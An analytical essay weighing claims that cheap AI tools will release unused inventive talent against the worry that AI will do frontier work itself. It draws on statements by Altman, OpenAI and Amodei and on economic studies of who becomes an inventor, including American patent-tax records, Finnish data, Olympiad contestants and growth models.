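# Does AI automation widen or narrow the set of people whose contributions matter?

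## The claim that AI will release unused talent

A small part of the population does nearly all the inventing and scientific discovery. The economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent records to tax records and found that family background has a considerable influence on who belongs to this group. Many other people probably have *latent talent*, meaning they could do inventive or scientific work but don't. Some lacked *exposure*, meaning contact in childhood or youth with people who invent or do research, through family, neighbours, school or work. Others had exposure but met a *barrier*, such as cost, missing training, discrimination or a lack of recognition.

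Artificial intelligence could change this in opposite directions. It can make the help people lack cheaper, so that more of them get as far as doing the work, but it can also do the work itself.

### Altman's case

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the hopeful view in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that there is "talent right now without the resources to fully express itself" and predicted large benefits for everyone if that changed.

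Altman estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. He argued that at that rate anyone could soon manage large numbers of *agents*, programs that work towards a goal over many steps, as if they were junior colleagues. His example was a software engineering agent that "will not have the biggest new ideas" and needs a lot of human supervision. A person's determination and sense of what to do would remain scarce, and AI would multiply both, so individuals would have "more impact than ever before, not less". Altman did not think equality would follow by itself, and raised the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

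In a September 2026 interview with Axios, Altman illustrated the argument with the "idea guy", the would-be founder with a plan and no technical skill, whom people in the start-up world used to mock. Altman now wants to fund people who understand their users deeply but cannot write code. One man he had met used an OpenAI model to make software for a tiny corner of one industry, and sold it to 50 customers at about $500 a month. If each of them pays that, the product earns about $300,000 a year. Altman reckoned that hiring engineers to write it would have cost millions, which few investors would have put up for that return.

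Axios was less optimistic about how many people this describes. In its experience, AI is a real help to a "very small percentage" of people, those who have ideas and are in a position to act on them. Americans did form more than 3 million businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for any January to June since the Census Bureau's figures began in 2005. But that boom started during the COVID pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, and most new businesses don't invent anything.

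### Time, tools and teaching

People who make this claim tend to combine three promises, and evidence for one does little to support the others. All three appear in Fidji Simo's essay *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (2025), written a few weeks before Simo became OpenAI's head of applications.

One promise is that AI will give people more free time. Simo notes that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands, and expects AI agents to give some of those hours back, as paid assistants already do for the rich. OpenAI has since called for rethinking the length of the workday, in a policy paper that Goldman (2026) reported on for Fortune. But according to TechRadar (2026), Altman thinks people love to work too much for AI to bring a four-day week. Any hours AI does free will release talent only in people who would spend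 them on inventive work.

Altman relies on the promise of cheap tools and expertise. The fullest statement of it is OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies. OpenAI argues that the late industrial economy kept skills such as software development, design and market research inside institutions, so anyone who needed them had to join an organisation, hire one or raise the money to build one. It says agents supply the same skills by the task, so a nurse or a mechanic could build and test a product before hiring anybody. OpenAI gives a modest example from its own finance team, where an employee with no coding background built a tool that turns monthly advertising forecasts into weekly and daily plans.

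OpenAI itself expects a "conversion gap" between those who can turn access to AI into useful work and those who cannot, and its figures suggest that one has already opened. In June 2026, the 10% of firms that used AI most generated 8.3 times as much model output per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes the gap to tools, training and reorganised work as well as access to the models. These figures compare firms, but individuals differ in the same respects.

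In *AI Won't Replace Human Creativity. It Will Unleash It* (2026), Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, uses history to argue that cheap tools will release unused talent. Lehrer argues that people have seldom lacked ideas, only the means to carry them out. His examples are the Romans, who understood the basic principles of steam power, and Leonardo da Vinci, who drew flying machines. But the Roman example also weakens the argument, because Lehrer grants that the Romans lacked the materials and the economic incentive, and cheap design skill would have supplied neither.

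Whether AI releases unused talent also depends on whom the tools reach. In *AI is transforming science*, James Manyika of Google and Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory DeepMind, argue that more researchers should have them (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026). *The Golden Age of Research Starts Now* (Liu, 2026) makes the bolder prediction of a wave of "citizen scientists" larger than any in history. This is the prediction that concerns unused talent, because researchers have already passed most of the barriers.

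The third promise is better teaching. Simo says people learn twice as much from an AI tutor as from a human one, but this is a company's claim and needs randomised trials to support it. If it held widely, AI tutoring would affect people earlier in life than the other two promises would, while they are still acquiring skills and aims. The difficulty is that the same machines can either prepare people to make discoveries or make the discoveries themselves. Altman (2025) came close to this point in a September blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, writing that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on Earth, and that a shortage of computing would force a choice between them.

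### The opposing worry

*Frontier work* is work that adds something nobody knew or could do before. The worry is that AI will do most of it. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, asks readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner". According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a 90% chance of something like this within ten years. cpwalker also quotes Amodei's earlier description of AI systems that would "perform, direct, and improve upon" nearly everything biologists do. If AI can direct research as well as perform it, people would also lose the supervising role that Altman reserves for them.

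In his 2026 essay, as the newsletter writer saanyaojha summarises it in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei argues that AI is advancing through levels of ability as well as across occupations. In coding, models went from mediocre to strong to very strong. AI might then displace people according to their general cognitive ability, whatever their occupation. That would be especially bad for people with unused talent, because someone who has just got past a barrier starts at a low level.

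Altman's forecasts are close to this. In *Too offbeat to automate?*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Letzing reports Altman's remark that AI might be only a couple of years from discoveries that humans cannot match. *Three Observations* describes agents that would not have the biggest new ideas, but that limit has not held. In September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* that one of the company's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question that had been open for roughly 90 years. By then, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

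Friar adds that people "still set research priorities and judge results". On this view, people keep the work of *judgement*, which is deciding which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and what they mean. If judgement stays with people, AI is what economists call a *complement* to them, meaning that it raises the value of their work. Where AI lowers that value, it is a *substitute*.

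Even AI that complements human work need not help everyone. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post, Altman expected many more people to make software and art, and experts to remain "much better than novices" if they took up the new tools. AI *opens* a task when more people become able to do it well, and *closes* it when the gains go to a smaller group of experts. Altman's prediction is consistent with either outcome. OpenAI concedes that agents may take over the entry-level tasks through which people acquire judgement.

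### When a contribution matters

A contribution *matters* if the result would have been worse, later or absent without it, given what other people and AI would have done. Under this definition, a person's work can stop mattering even if they do it as well as they did last year, because a machine now does it too.

Taking part is different from making a contribution that matters. OpenAI's test for its participation economy is whether people can "initiate, decide, create, or own" more than before, and they could do so without changing any result. Figures from the United States suggest that the two are only loosely connected. Drona Gaddam (2026), a school student writing for a University of Chicago economics site, notes that the number of pupils sitting a national exam in computer science principles rose from 72,187 in 2018 to 175,261 in 2024. Yet the US patent office reported in May 2024 that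 women were still only 12.8% of named inventors. An *inventor* here is a person named on a patent or patent application, which is a usable but imperfect measure of invention. Gaddam's explanation is that invention needs mentors, money and contacts as well as information, and only information became easier to get. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of those pupils were still too young to hold patents, as Gaddam partly acknowledges.

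AI can increase the number of people who take part in a field while reducing the number whose contributions matter. Some amateurs now get new proofs out of AI systems. Suppose one of them gets a proof that the next person to type in the question would also have got. One more person has taken part in mathematics, but the amateur's contribution hardly matters, and the mathematician who would have proved the result a year later now matters less.

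Pay can also be a poor measure of how much a person's contribution matters. Einstein worked out the theory of relativity while holding a low-level job at a patent office, as Letzing recounts, and his wages were for the office work. Altman's software seller may be the opposite case, with a good income from a program that any of the 50 customers could perhaps have a model write next month.

People can also make contributions that matter without getting much public credit. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI "would not be OpenAI without" the researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who "have not gotten enough public credit". They had scaled up reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward, when the conventional wisdom was that it did not scale. Altman was praising his own employees, and another laboratory might have tried the same thing a year later. Their contribution would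 then be smaller, but it would still matter, because the definition includes work without which a result would have come later.

### Ten thousand able people

An example with made-up numbers shows how the hopeful claim and the worry can both be true. In it, 10,000 people have the ability to do frontier work, but each stage on the way to doing it lets only some of them through. AI then makes tools and expertise cheap, which doubles the share of people with enough resources from 40% to 80%. Finally, AI does the work of nine in ten of those who get through, as well as they would have done it.

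| Stage | Share who pass, before AI | People left | Share who pass, with AI | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the ability | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Have exposure | 30% | 3,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Get training | 50% | 1,500 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Have resources | 40% | 600 | 80% | 1,200 |
| Win recognition | 50% | 300 | 50% | 600 |
| Do work that AI would not do as well | 100% | 300 | 10% | 60 |

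In this imaginary world, Altman is right through the fifth row, where the number of people doing recognised frontier work doubles. But in the last row, the number of people whose contributions matter falls by 80%.

If AI multiplies the number of people who get through by *k*, the number who matter grows only if AI can replace less than 1 − 1/*k* of those who get through. For example, if twice as many people get through, the number who matter grows only if AI can replace fewer than half of them.

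The three promises differ in how much replacement would cancel their gains. Cheap tools could raise the number of contributors from 300 to 750 at most, even if every trained person had all the resources they needed, and AI would cancel that gain by replacing 60% of them. Teaching that gave everyone both exposure and training would raise the number from 300 to 2,000, and AI would have to replace 85% of them to cancel the gain. But teaching takes most of a childhood to produce results, and AI will keep improving in the meantime. Free time counts as a resource here, so it too could raise the number to 750 at most.

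The table also assumes that half of the people with resources win recognition, however many there are, but the number who can be recognized may be limited. The Long Horizon's *The Permanent Underclass Narrative Gets It Backwards*, a 2026 newsletter essay, describes four filters that ideas must pass: someone must have the idea, someone must listen, someone must pay, and people must adopt it. If the first two each stop 95%, again an illustrative figure, only 0.25% of possible ideas get past them. According to the essay, insiders already produce enough proposals to fill everyone's attention. Suppose funders and journals in the example have room for only 300 people. Doubling the share of people with resources then does not increase the number recognized, and after AI replaces nine in ten, 30 people matter instead of 60. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all*, a reply to *Three Observations*,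 similarly objects that ideas meet resistance in political, economic and cultural institutions, and that cheap intelligence does not remove it.

The makeup of the group changes along with its size. If AI replaces newcomers and established people at the same rate, the 60 who still matter are 30 of the original 300 and 30 newcomers whom cheap tools let in. Altman's remark about experts and novices gives some reason to expect that AI would replace the newcomers faster, in which case most of the remaining group would come from the original 300.

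Discovery does not fall, because AI produces the other 540 people's results just as well, and cheap AI would probably produce many more. The count in the last row measures how much discovery depends on people, and on how many people.

To fill the table with real numbers, researchers need the pre-AI values of the first four shares, which they can partly estimate from records of schooling, income and patents. They also need trials that measure how far each share moves when people get money, teaching or an AI tool. The replacement rate is the hardest to estimate because it differs between fields and shifts with each new model. Counting AI users does not measure it, since someone who works with AI all day may be adding a great deal or nothing.

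## Records of who becomes an inventor

American records give rough counterparts for some of the made-up shares in that example. A patent gives an inventor's name and town but not age, sex or family background, so until recently economists knew little about where inventors came from. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, matched the names on US patents and patent applications from 1996 to 2014 to federal tax records. They matched 88% of the names, which gave them 1.2 million inventors.

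Tax returns list a family's children, so the economists could also link many people to their parents. They did this for 16.4 million Americans born between 1980 and 1984, of whom 34,973, or about 2 in 1,000, had become inventors by 2014. They then added school records for 2.5 million children from New York City public schools. Many of those children were still too young to have patented anything, so the analysis of test scores uses about 430,000 of them. Only 452 of these were inventors, a small number to divide by income, race, sex and score.

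The family records leave out people who moved to the United States as adults. They also cover only the early part of careers, because the oldest people in them were 32 when the tax data ended. To check whether poorer children simply patent later, Bell and colleagues looked at people born in 1971 and 1972, whom they could follow to about age 40. Parental income mattered in much the same way, but that sample had only 131 inventors.

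Patents are a more awkward measure. Many inventions are never patented, and many patents are unimportant. The typical inventor in the data has one application, which later patents have cited once. When Bell and colleagues counted only people whose patents were among the 5% most cited for their age group, the income gap looked the same. But this check still leaves out work that nobody patents, such as mathematical proofs, most basic science and a lot of software. Altman's software seller would probably not appear as an inventor in these records. Also, 70% of patents come from people at companies with more than 100 employees, so the records partly measure who gets hired by such companies. That limits what they can show about people who work alone with AI agents.

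### Gaps by family, race and sex

Children of the richest 1% of parents become inventors about ten times as often as children whose parents earn less than the median. Bell and colleagues gave the rates behind this comparison in slides for a June 2018 talk.

| Sample | Group | Inventors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans born 1980–84 | Parents' income below the median | 0.84 |
| | Parents' income in the top 1% | 8.3 |
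| | Father not an inventor | 2.0 |
| | Father an inventor | 18.0 |
| New York City pupils | Hispanic | 0.2 |
| | Black | 0.5 |
| | White | 1.6 |
| | Asian | 3.3 |

The New York rates are lower because more than three-quarters of the city's public school pupils come from families below the national median income. Some of the rates are also based on very few inventors, such as the Hispanic rate, which corresponds to roughly 30.

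Money probably doesn't fully explain why children from richer families are more likely to become inventors. Children at the 99th percentile of parental income become inventors at a 22% higher rate than those at the 95th, even though families at the 95th can already afford computers and tutors. Children of the top 1% are also 27 times as likely as children from below-median families to reach the top 1% of earners, so part of the gap in patenting may come from advantages that help in any career.

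Family income explains part of the racial gap in who becomes an inventor. When Bell and colleagues adjusted the New York figures so that every group had the same family incomes as white pupils, the gap between Black and white pupils fell by about half. The gap between Hispanic and white pupils hardly changed, and Asian pupils' lead over white pupils grew.

Women were 7% of the inventors born in 1940 and 18% of those born in 1980. If their share keeps rising at that rate, it will reach half in another 118 years.

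The patent office's more recent figure for women, 12.8% in 2024, is almost the same as the 13% in Bell and colleagues' data for 1996 to 2014. Gaddam notes that the patent office also reported that white Americans are three times as likely to invent as Black Americans. Bell and colleagues had found the same ratio in New York, so the patent office may have been repeating their estimate. A national strategy document can also use numbers that are several years old. Neither figure can show whether AI has changed who invents, because patents usually come years after the work behind them.

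Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented as often as white men from the richest fifth of families. Other economists have tried to estimate how much growth equal access would bring. But some of the people who would become inventors already do other valuable work, so the gain to society would be smaller than the gain in patents.

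### How much ability explains

To test whether children from rich families invent more because they are better at the skills it requires, Bell and colleagues used maths scores from third grade, when pupils are eight or nine. The scores predicted invention well, and English scores added nothing once the maths score was known. Children below the 90th percentile in maths rarely became inventors, even if they came from advantaged families. The unused talent in these records is therefore mostly among children near the top in maths.

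Bell and colleagues then estimated how often New York pupils from outside the city's richest fifth of families would have become inventors if their third-grade maths scores had matched those of the richest fifth. Their rate would have risen from 0.52 per 1,000 to 0.96, compared with 1.93 for the richest fifth, so third-grade scores explain 31% of the gap. Among pupils with scores in the top 5%, those from the richest fifth were still more than twice as likely to become inventors.

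By eighth grade, when pupils are 13 or 14, maths scores explain 48% of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families. Bell and colleagues extended the trend back to birth and estimated that ability would explain only 5.7% of the gap at that point, which suggests that poorer children start out nearly level and fall behind at school. But that estimate extends a line drawn through six school years back over eight years with no tests.

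Scores explain much less of the other gaps. Third-grade scores account for under a tenth of the gap between Black and white pupils and 2.4% of the gap between boys and girls. Even eighth-grade scores account for only 8.5% of the gender gap.

The rise between third and eighth grade may occur because poorer children learn less in worse schools and surroundings, or because tests measure ability better as children get older. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out the second explanation. A maths test at eight may also miss much of what makes a good inventor, in which case ability could explain more than 31% of the gap. But home life has already affected children by that age, so ability could also explain less.

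Finland has a better measure, the intelligence test its army gives recruits. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The social origins of inventors*, combined the scores with records of income and patents. The scores come almost entirely from men because Finland conscripts only men. As Aghion and colleagues point out, education in Finland is free up to and including university, but a Finn's chance of becoming an inventor still rises steeply with his father's income. *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (2017), a summary by the same economists, shows the American and Finnish curves side by side. Both curves rise with the father's income, but neither is close to a straight line.

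In the Finnish economists' model of who becomes an inventor, IQ accounted for 66% of the explained variation and parents' education for 16%, according to the extract in *The social origins of inventors* (2017), a Marginal Revolution blog post about their paper. Parents' education accounted for much more of the explained variation in who becomes a doctor (40%) or a lawyer (53%). Controlling for IQ and parents' education greatly reduced the effect of parental income on invention but did not eliminate it.

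The Finnish and American results are compatible because they address different questions. The Finnish percentages concern what separates inventors from everyone else, while Bell and colleagues ask why rich children become inventors more often than poor ones. Height strongly affects who plays professional basketball, but it can't explain why one town produces more players than another if people in both towns are equally tall. Similarly, ability could be the main thing inventors have in common and still explain less than a third of the gap in invention between rich and poor children.

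The 66% also depends on what else is in the model. An earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), included the child's own education, which accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, while IQ accounted for 16.8%. IQ affects invention partly by affecting how far people go in school, so a model that includes schooling attributes less of the variation to IQ. Men also take the army's test after most of their schooling, which may have raised their scores.

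In *Parental Education and Invention*, the same team (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1.45 million Finns and again found that parental income mattered much less once they took account of parents' education. Because educated parents may also pass on ability, the team used distance to the nearest university, which affects people's chances of getting a master's degree for reasons that have little to do with talent. They found that a parent's degree had a large effect on whether the child became an inventor. The method works only if living near a university affects children solely through their parents' education. That is open to doubt, since a child who grows up near a university may also meet more researchers.

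### Growing up near inventors

In the American data, the children of inventors become inventors nine times as often as other children. Inherited ability, money, a good school or a parent's contacts could cause this. Bell and colleagues separated the effect of exposure to invention from most of these by looking at exactly what people patented.

The US patent office sorts patents into 445 technology classes, some of them very similar, such as modulators and demodulators. Bell and colleagues counted two classes as close if many inventors held patents in both. They found that nearly 1 in 1,000 children of inventors patented in exactly the father's class, but fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patented in the next closest one, not counting patents that father and child held together.

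General ability, a good school or a wealthy home should raise a child's chances of inventing about equally in two neighbouring technology classes. A gene that helps someone invent amplifiers, for example, would probably help with antennas too. If so, the sharp drop between neighbouring classes must come from something the child learned or gained from the parent. On this reasoning, Bell and colleagues estimated that having an inventor for a father raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by at least 35%.

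The same pattern held outside the family. Children whose parents weren't inventors were more likely to invent if many people in their father's industry did. This link was 85% weaker for inventions in the ten closest technology classes than for inventions in the industry's own. Where children grew up mattered too. The San Jose area, which includes Silicon Valley, produced 5.4 inventors per 1,000 children, the highest rate of any large area.

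Children often stay near home, and Silicon Valley has many jobs that lead to patents, so these local differences might reflect adult jobs more than childhood. Bell and colleagues compared people who had moved away and now lived in the same place. Most of the link between childhood area and patenting remained. Among adults in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices.

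Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if local women did, but the number of local men who did made little difference. Boys followed local men in the same way. A cause other than exposure to inventors would have to vary by both narrow technology and sex, which rules out most of the obvious candidates, such as school quality. Bell and colleagues estimated that the gender gap in invention would be 55% smaller if girls met as many female inventors as boys meet male ones.

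Comparing neighbouring classes still can't show that exposure creates inventors. A girl who grows up around women who invent medical devices might have invented something anyway, and her surroundings may only have steered her towards medical devices. The 2018 slides describe a test of whether exposure raises the total number of inventors. It compares children whose families moved to a high-invention area early in childhood with those who moved later. The ones who moved earlier were more likely to become inventors of any kind, a result that also appears in the final version of the study, *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). All these families chose to move to such areas, so the test removes much of the difference between families who move and families who don't. But parents who move with a toddler may still differ from parents who move with a teenager.

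The 2017 paper estimated that moving a child from an area at the 25th percentile for invention, such as New Orleans, to one at the 75th percentile, such as Austin, would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17% to 50%. The lower figure seems to count only the part of the link between childhood area and invention that is specific to the exact technology class, which was about 35% of the total. The published estimate is 37%. Since only about 2 people in 1,000 become inventors by their early thirties, a 37% rise means less than one extra inventor for every 1,000 children who move.

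The records also do not show what exposure consists of. Children near inventors may pick up particular skills, hear about careers they would not have considered, find a role model, or know someone who can get them an internship. Bell and colleagues could not separate these, and an AI tutor could provide some of them much more easily than others.

### The career model

Bell and colleagues use the term "lost Einsteins" for people who would have made important inventions if they had been exposed to innovation. Einstein himself had such exposure. Gaddam recounts that he spent time as a child at his father and uncle's electrical business, and that a medical student called Max Talmey brought science books to family dinners.

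To work out which policies might help such people become inventors, the economists built a simple model of career choice. It appeared in the 2017 paper and later moved to a companion paper, Bell, Chetty and colleagues' *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019). In the model, people without exposure never consider becoming inventors. The rest compare what they expect to earn from inventing with the wage they could get elsewhere, and become inventors if they are able enough for inventing to pay better. Taxes and any cost of getting started reduce what they earn from inventing.

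The model assumes that a few inventors produce most of the value because the tax records suggest this. Between the ages of 40 and 50, the median inventor earned $114,000 a year, while the top 1% earned more than $1.6 million and received 22% of all inventors' income. People with the most cited patents earned the most, which suggests that pay roughly follows the importance of the work. Patent royalties made up less than 3% of income, even for inventors with highly cited patents.

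When people know their own ability in advance, the model reduces to two short formulas. Here *e* is the share of people with exposure and *c* is the share of an inventor's earnings that goes on taxes or costs:

- number of inventors = constant × *e* × (1 − *c*)^1.26
- total value of their inventions = constant × *e* × (1 − *c*)^0.26

The number 1.26 describes how unequal inventors' incomes are. Doubling exposure doubles both the number of inventors and the value of their inventions, because the newly exposed people are as able on average as those who already had exposure. Lowering costs raises the total value much less. A cost of 40% reduces the number of inventors by 48% but the value of their inventions by only 12.5%, because it keeps out the least able potential inventors, while the most able invent anyway.

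The four-to-one difference between white men from the richest fifth and the average American gives a rough estimate of *e*. If exposure explained all of that difference and all of those men were exposed, about a quarter of Americans would be exposed, close to the 30% in the made-up example. The true share would be higher if other factors explain part of the difference, and lower if many of those men also lack exposure.

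Bell and colleagues directly tested whether costs or exposure keep people from becoming inventors. If women or people who grew up poorer faced higher costs, only the best of them would become inventors, and their inventions would be better on average than those of other inventors. Instead, their patents get about as many citations, and their incomes are similar or lower. Bell and colleagues note that discrimination could also explain this result if it kept people out and held back those who got in, hiding their greater ability.

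Evidence from universities also suggests that costs late in the process of becoming an inventor matter less than what happens in childhood. At the ten colleges whose students were most likely to become inventors, such as MIT, 7.1% of students from the richest 1% of families became inventors, compared with 4.0% of students from below-median families. Nationally, the difference is tenfold. But students from poorer families who get into these colleges have already overcome a great deal, so they may not be representative of those who never applied.

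### Cheap AI tools in the model

The cheap tools and expertise that Altman promises would lower *c*. If costs take 40% of what inventors could earn and AI removes them completely, the formulas give about 90% more inventors but only about 14% more value. The average newcomer therefore produces about a sixth as much as the average existing inventor. People without exposure do not respond to the lower costs.

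The newcomers are also the people AI could replace most easily. If AI can soon do the work of a middling inventor, it will match many of the people brought in by cheap tools before it matches the stars. In that case, most of the 90% would not make contributions that matter in the sense used here. Teaching that exposed more children to invention would bring in future stars at the same rate as everyone else, and AI would take longer to match those stars.

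The model can also show how AI might keep people from becoming inventors. It holds inventors' pay fixed, but AI that does their work would probably reduce it, and lower pay has the same effect in the formulas as a higher cost. If AI removed the 40% cost but also cut inventors' earnings by 40%, the two changes would cancel and no more people would become inventors than before.

These predictions depend on assumptions that Bell and colleagues describe as conventional but untested. An important one is that people dislike risk. In a version of the model where success depends mostly on luck, a 40% tax on inventors' income reduces the value of inventions by only 9.4% if people are fairly cautious, but by 70.5% if they don't mind risk at all. Cheap tools could therefore do much more good than the main version of the model predicts if would-be inventors don't mind risk. That may be true of many company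 founders, but it probably isn't true of employees of large firms, who file most patents.

The model also assumes that AI only lowers costs. Gaddam argues that AI increases exposure too, since a student with no inventors nearby can now ask a chatbot to explain things and help with research. If exposure is mainly a matter of information, a chatbot might give every child some of what children in Silicon Valley get from their neighbours. The results for girls count against this. Male inventors know as much about their fields as female ones, yet having more of them nearby did little to make girls more likely to become inventors. Information alone would not produce that difference, though the difference could arise if girls talk more to the women around them. If children need someone to imitate, or someone who can offer a summer job, a chatbot is a poor substitute.

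Childhood exposure to invention also takes decades to produce results. Bell and colleagues say that inventors tend to make their most cited inventions in their mid-forties, although the abstract of the companion paper gives the age as around 40. The share of workers who make highly cited inventions falls by two-thirds between 40 and 60. A ten-year-old in 2026 will turn 40 in 2056, so a programme exposing today's children to invention would produce most of its best results in the 2050s and 2060s. Cheap tools could immediately help adults who have already had this exposure. Bell and colleagues measured exposure only in childhood, so the records provide little evidence about people who first meet an inventor, or a capable AI, at 35.

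## Estimates of how much talent goes unused

Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if access were equal, but they don't estimate how many more inventions there would be. To find out what the missing people might have produced, some economists have followed equally able teenagers from different countries through their careers. Others have modeled an economy with barriers and calculated how much richer it becomes without them. The results range from 10% more mathematics papers to 70% faster economic growth, but they measure such different things that the smaller number isn't necessarily the more cautious estimate.

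### Olympiad contestants with equal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school pupils under 20. Each country sends up to six contestants, who all attempt the same six problems, worth seven points each. The scores therefore provide a measure of ability that works across countries, which the American patent records lacked. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematics doctorates, papers and citations.

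Each extra point scored was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize.

International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from low-income countries scored slightly higher than those from rich ones. But when Agarwal and Gaule compared people with the same score in the same year, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to earn one at a leading department. They also published about 29% fewer papers and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these last two gaps as 34% and 56%, but those figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which overstate large gaps when read as percentages.

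To size the loss, the two economists multiplied each group's shortfall in papers by its share of the contestants:

- low-income countries: 11% of contestants × 34% = 3.7%
- lower-middle-income countries: 23% × 19% = 4.5%
- upper-middle-income countries: 18% × 8% = 1.5%

Together these come to about 10% more papers and 17% more citations. The contestants wrote a little over 15,000 papers, so the loss is around 1,500 papers over several decades, which is small because the group is small.

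The true loss is probably much larger. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Most of the unused talent in poor countries therefore never reached the competition, and those who did had already got past many barriers.

Other considerations suggest that 10% is too high even for this group. Contestants from poorer countries may train harder for the Olympiad, in which case they would have somewhat less ability than contestants from richer countries with the same scores. They may also care less about mathematics and more about the university place a medal can win them, although Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that they had moved into other academic fields or prominent jobs in industry instead. Mathematics also has a limited number of posts, so a newcomer's papers may partly replace someone else's. Agarwal and Gaule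 cite evidence that Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after 1991 displaced some Americans.

### Where the 42% comes from

Xavier Jaravel, an economist who worked with Bell and Chetty on the patent records, gives a much larger estimate in *Innovation's Unseen Frontier* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He writes that the scientific output of future generations could rise by as much as 42% if talented young people everywhere had equal opportunities.

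The calculation behind that number covers only Olympiad contestants. It comes from a working paper by Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, and estimates what would happen if every contestant who dreams of studying in the United States could go.

One study found that, among about 2,200 medallists from the 1980s and 1990s, those who had moved to the United States had roughly five times the citation-weighted output of those who stayed at home, holding score, year and home country fixed. The study also surveyed 610 mostly recent contestants. Of those from developing countries, 66% would have liked to take their first degree in the United States, and 25% did.

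| | Share of contestants now | Share if dreams came true | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 67% | 48% | 1 |
| Move to the US | 15% | 41% | 4.2 |
| Move elsewhere | 19% | 11% | 2.2 |

Total output per 100 contestants rises 42%, from about 172 to 244. The entries in the last column should be 5.2 and 3.2, because 4.2 is how much *more* the migrants produce. Correcting them changes the rise only slightly, to 44%.

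A much bigger problem is that the calculation attributes the whole difference in productivity between migrants and stayers to moving. People who get to the United States may be more determined, or better at mathematics in ways that an Olympiad score misses. If these traits explained half of the difference, the corrected gain would fall from 44% to about 29%. The calculation also applies the productivity of medallists who were working in the United States in 2016 to young people who want to study there, some of whom would go home afterwards. It assumes that newcomers take nobody's place.

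The published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), raises the figure to "up to 50%" and describes it as the effect of removing constraints on immigration. It also finds that migrants gain mostly by being more productive academics, rather than by being more likely to become academics. That leaves some room for AI, which might give a mathematician in a poor country part of what an American department provides, though not its colleagues or salary. Cheaper software also does not remove the most common obstacle in the survey, which was tuition or living costs. Among respondents from developing countries, 57% called these a very important reason for not applying to American universities.

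Neither 42% nor 50% measures equal opportunity in Jaravel's sense, which would include all the children who never learn that the Olympiad exists.

### Taking barriers out of a model

White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, reason that inborn talent for medicine or law cannot have shifted between groups in fifty years. Many women and Black men in 1960 must therefore have been in jobs that suited them less well than other jobs they could have done.

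Hsieh and colleagues use a Roy model, in which each person has a different mix of abilities and chooses the occupation that pays best for that mix. Barriers distort that choice, and they infer the size of the barriers from who does which job. Depending on the version of the model, they find that better use of talent explains between 20% and 40% of growth in market output per person from 1960 to 2010. An earlier draft put it at 15 to 20% of growth in output per worker. Even the low end, about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, makes income about 16% higher after fifty years.

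This is good evidence that wasted talent can cause large losses, but most of it concerns work other than invention. Inventions can benefit more people, since a better surgical technique can help every surgeon's patients rather than just one surgeon's.

Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023), in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, built a model in which men and women have the same spread of inventive ability. All men are exposed to invention but only 11% of women are, a share the economists chose so that the model would match women's actual share of inventors. When every woman is exposed, labour productivity growth in the model rises from 2.0% to 3.44% a year.

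The number of inventors rises by only 37% because able newcomers push out weaker inventors. That raises the average inventor's output by 23%, and together the two effects increase total research effort by about 69%. A small number of people account for much of the gain. Giving exposure to only the most able 1% of women raises growth to 2.91%, and giving it to only the most able 0.1% still raises growth to 2.53%.

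The result depends on how unequal inventive ability is and on what keeps women from inventing. If ability is spread much more evenly, the gain falls from 1.44 percentage points to 0.80. If the barrier is lower pay for inventing rather than a lack of exposure, the most able women invent anyway, and the gain is only 0.38 points. Bell and colleagues' career model works the same way, and their evidence for exposure is the main reason to prefer the higher number.

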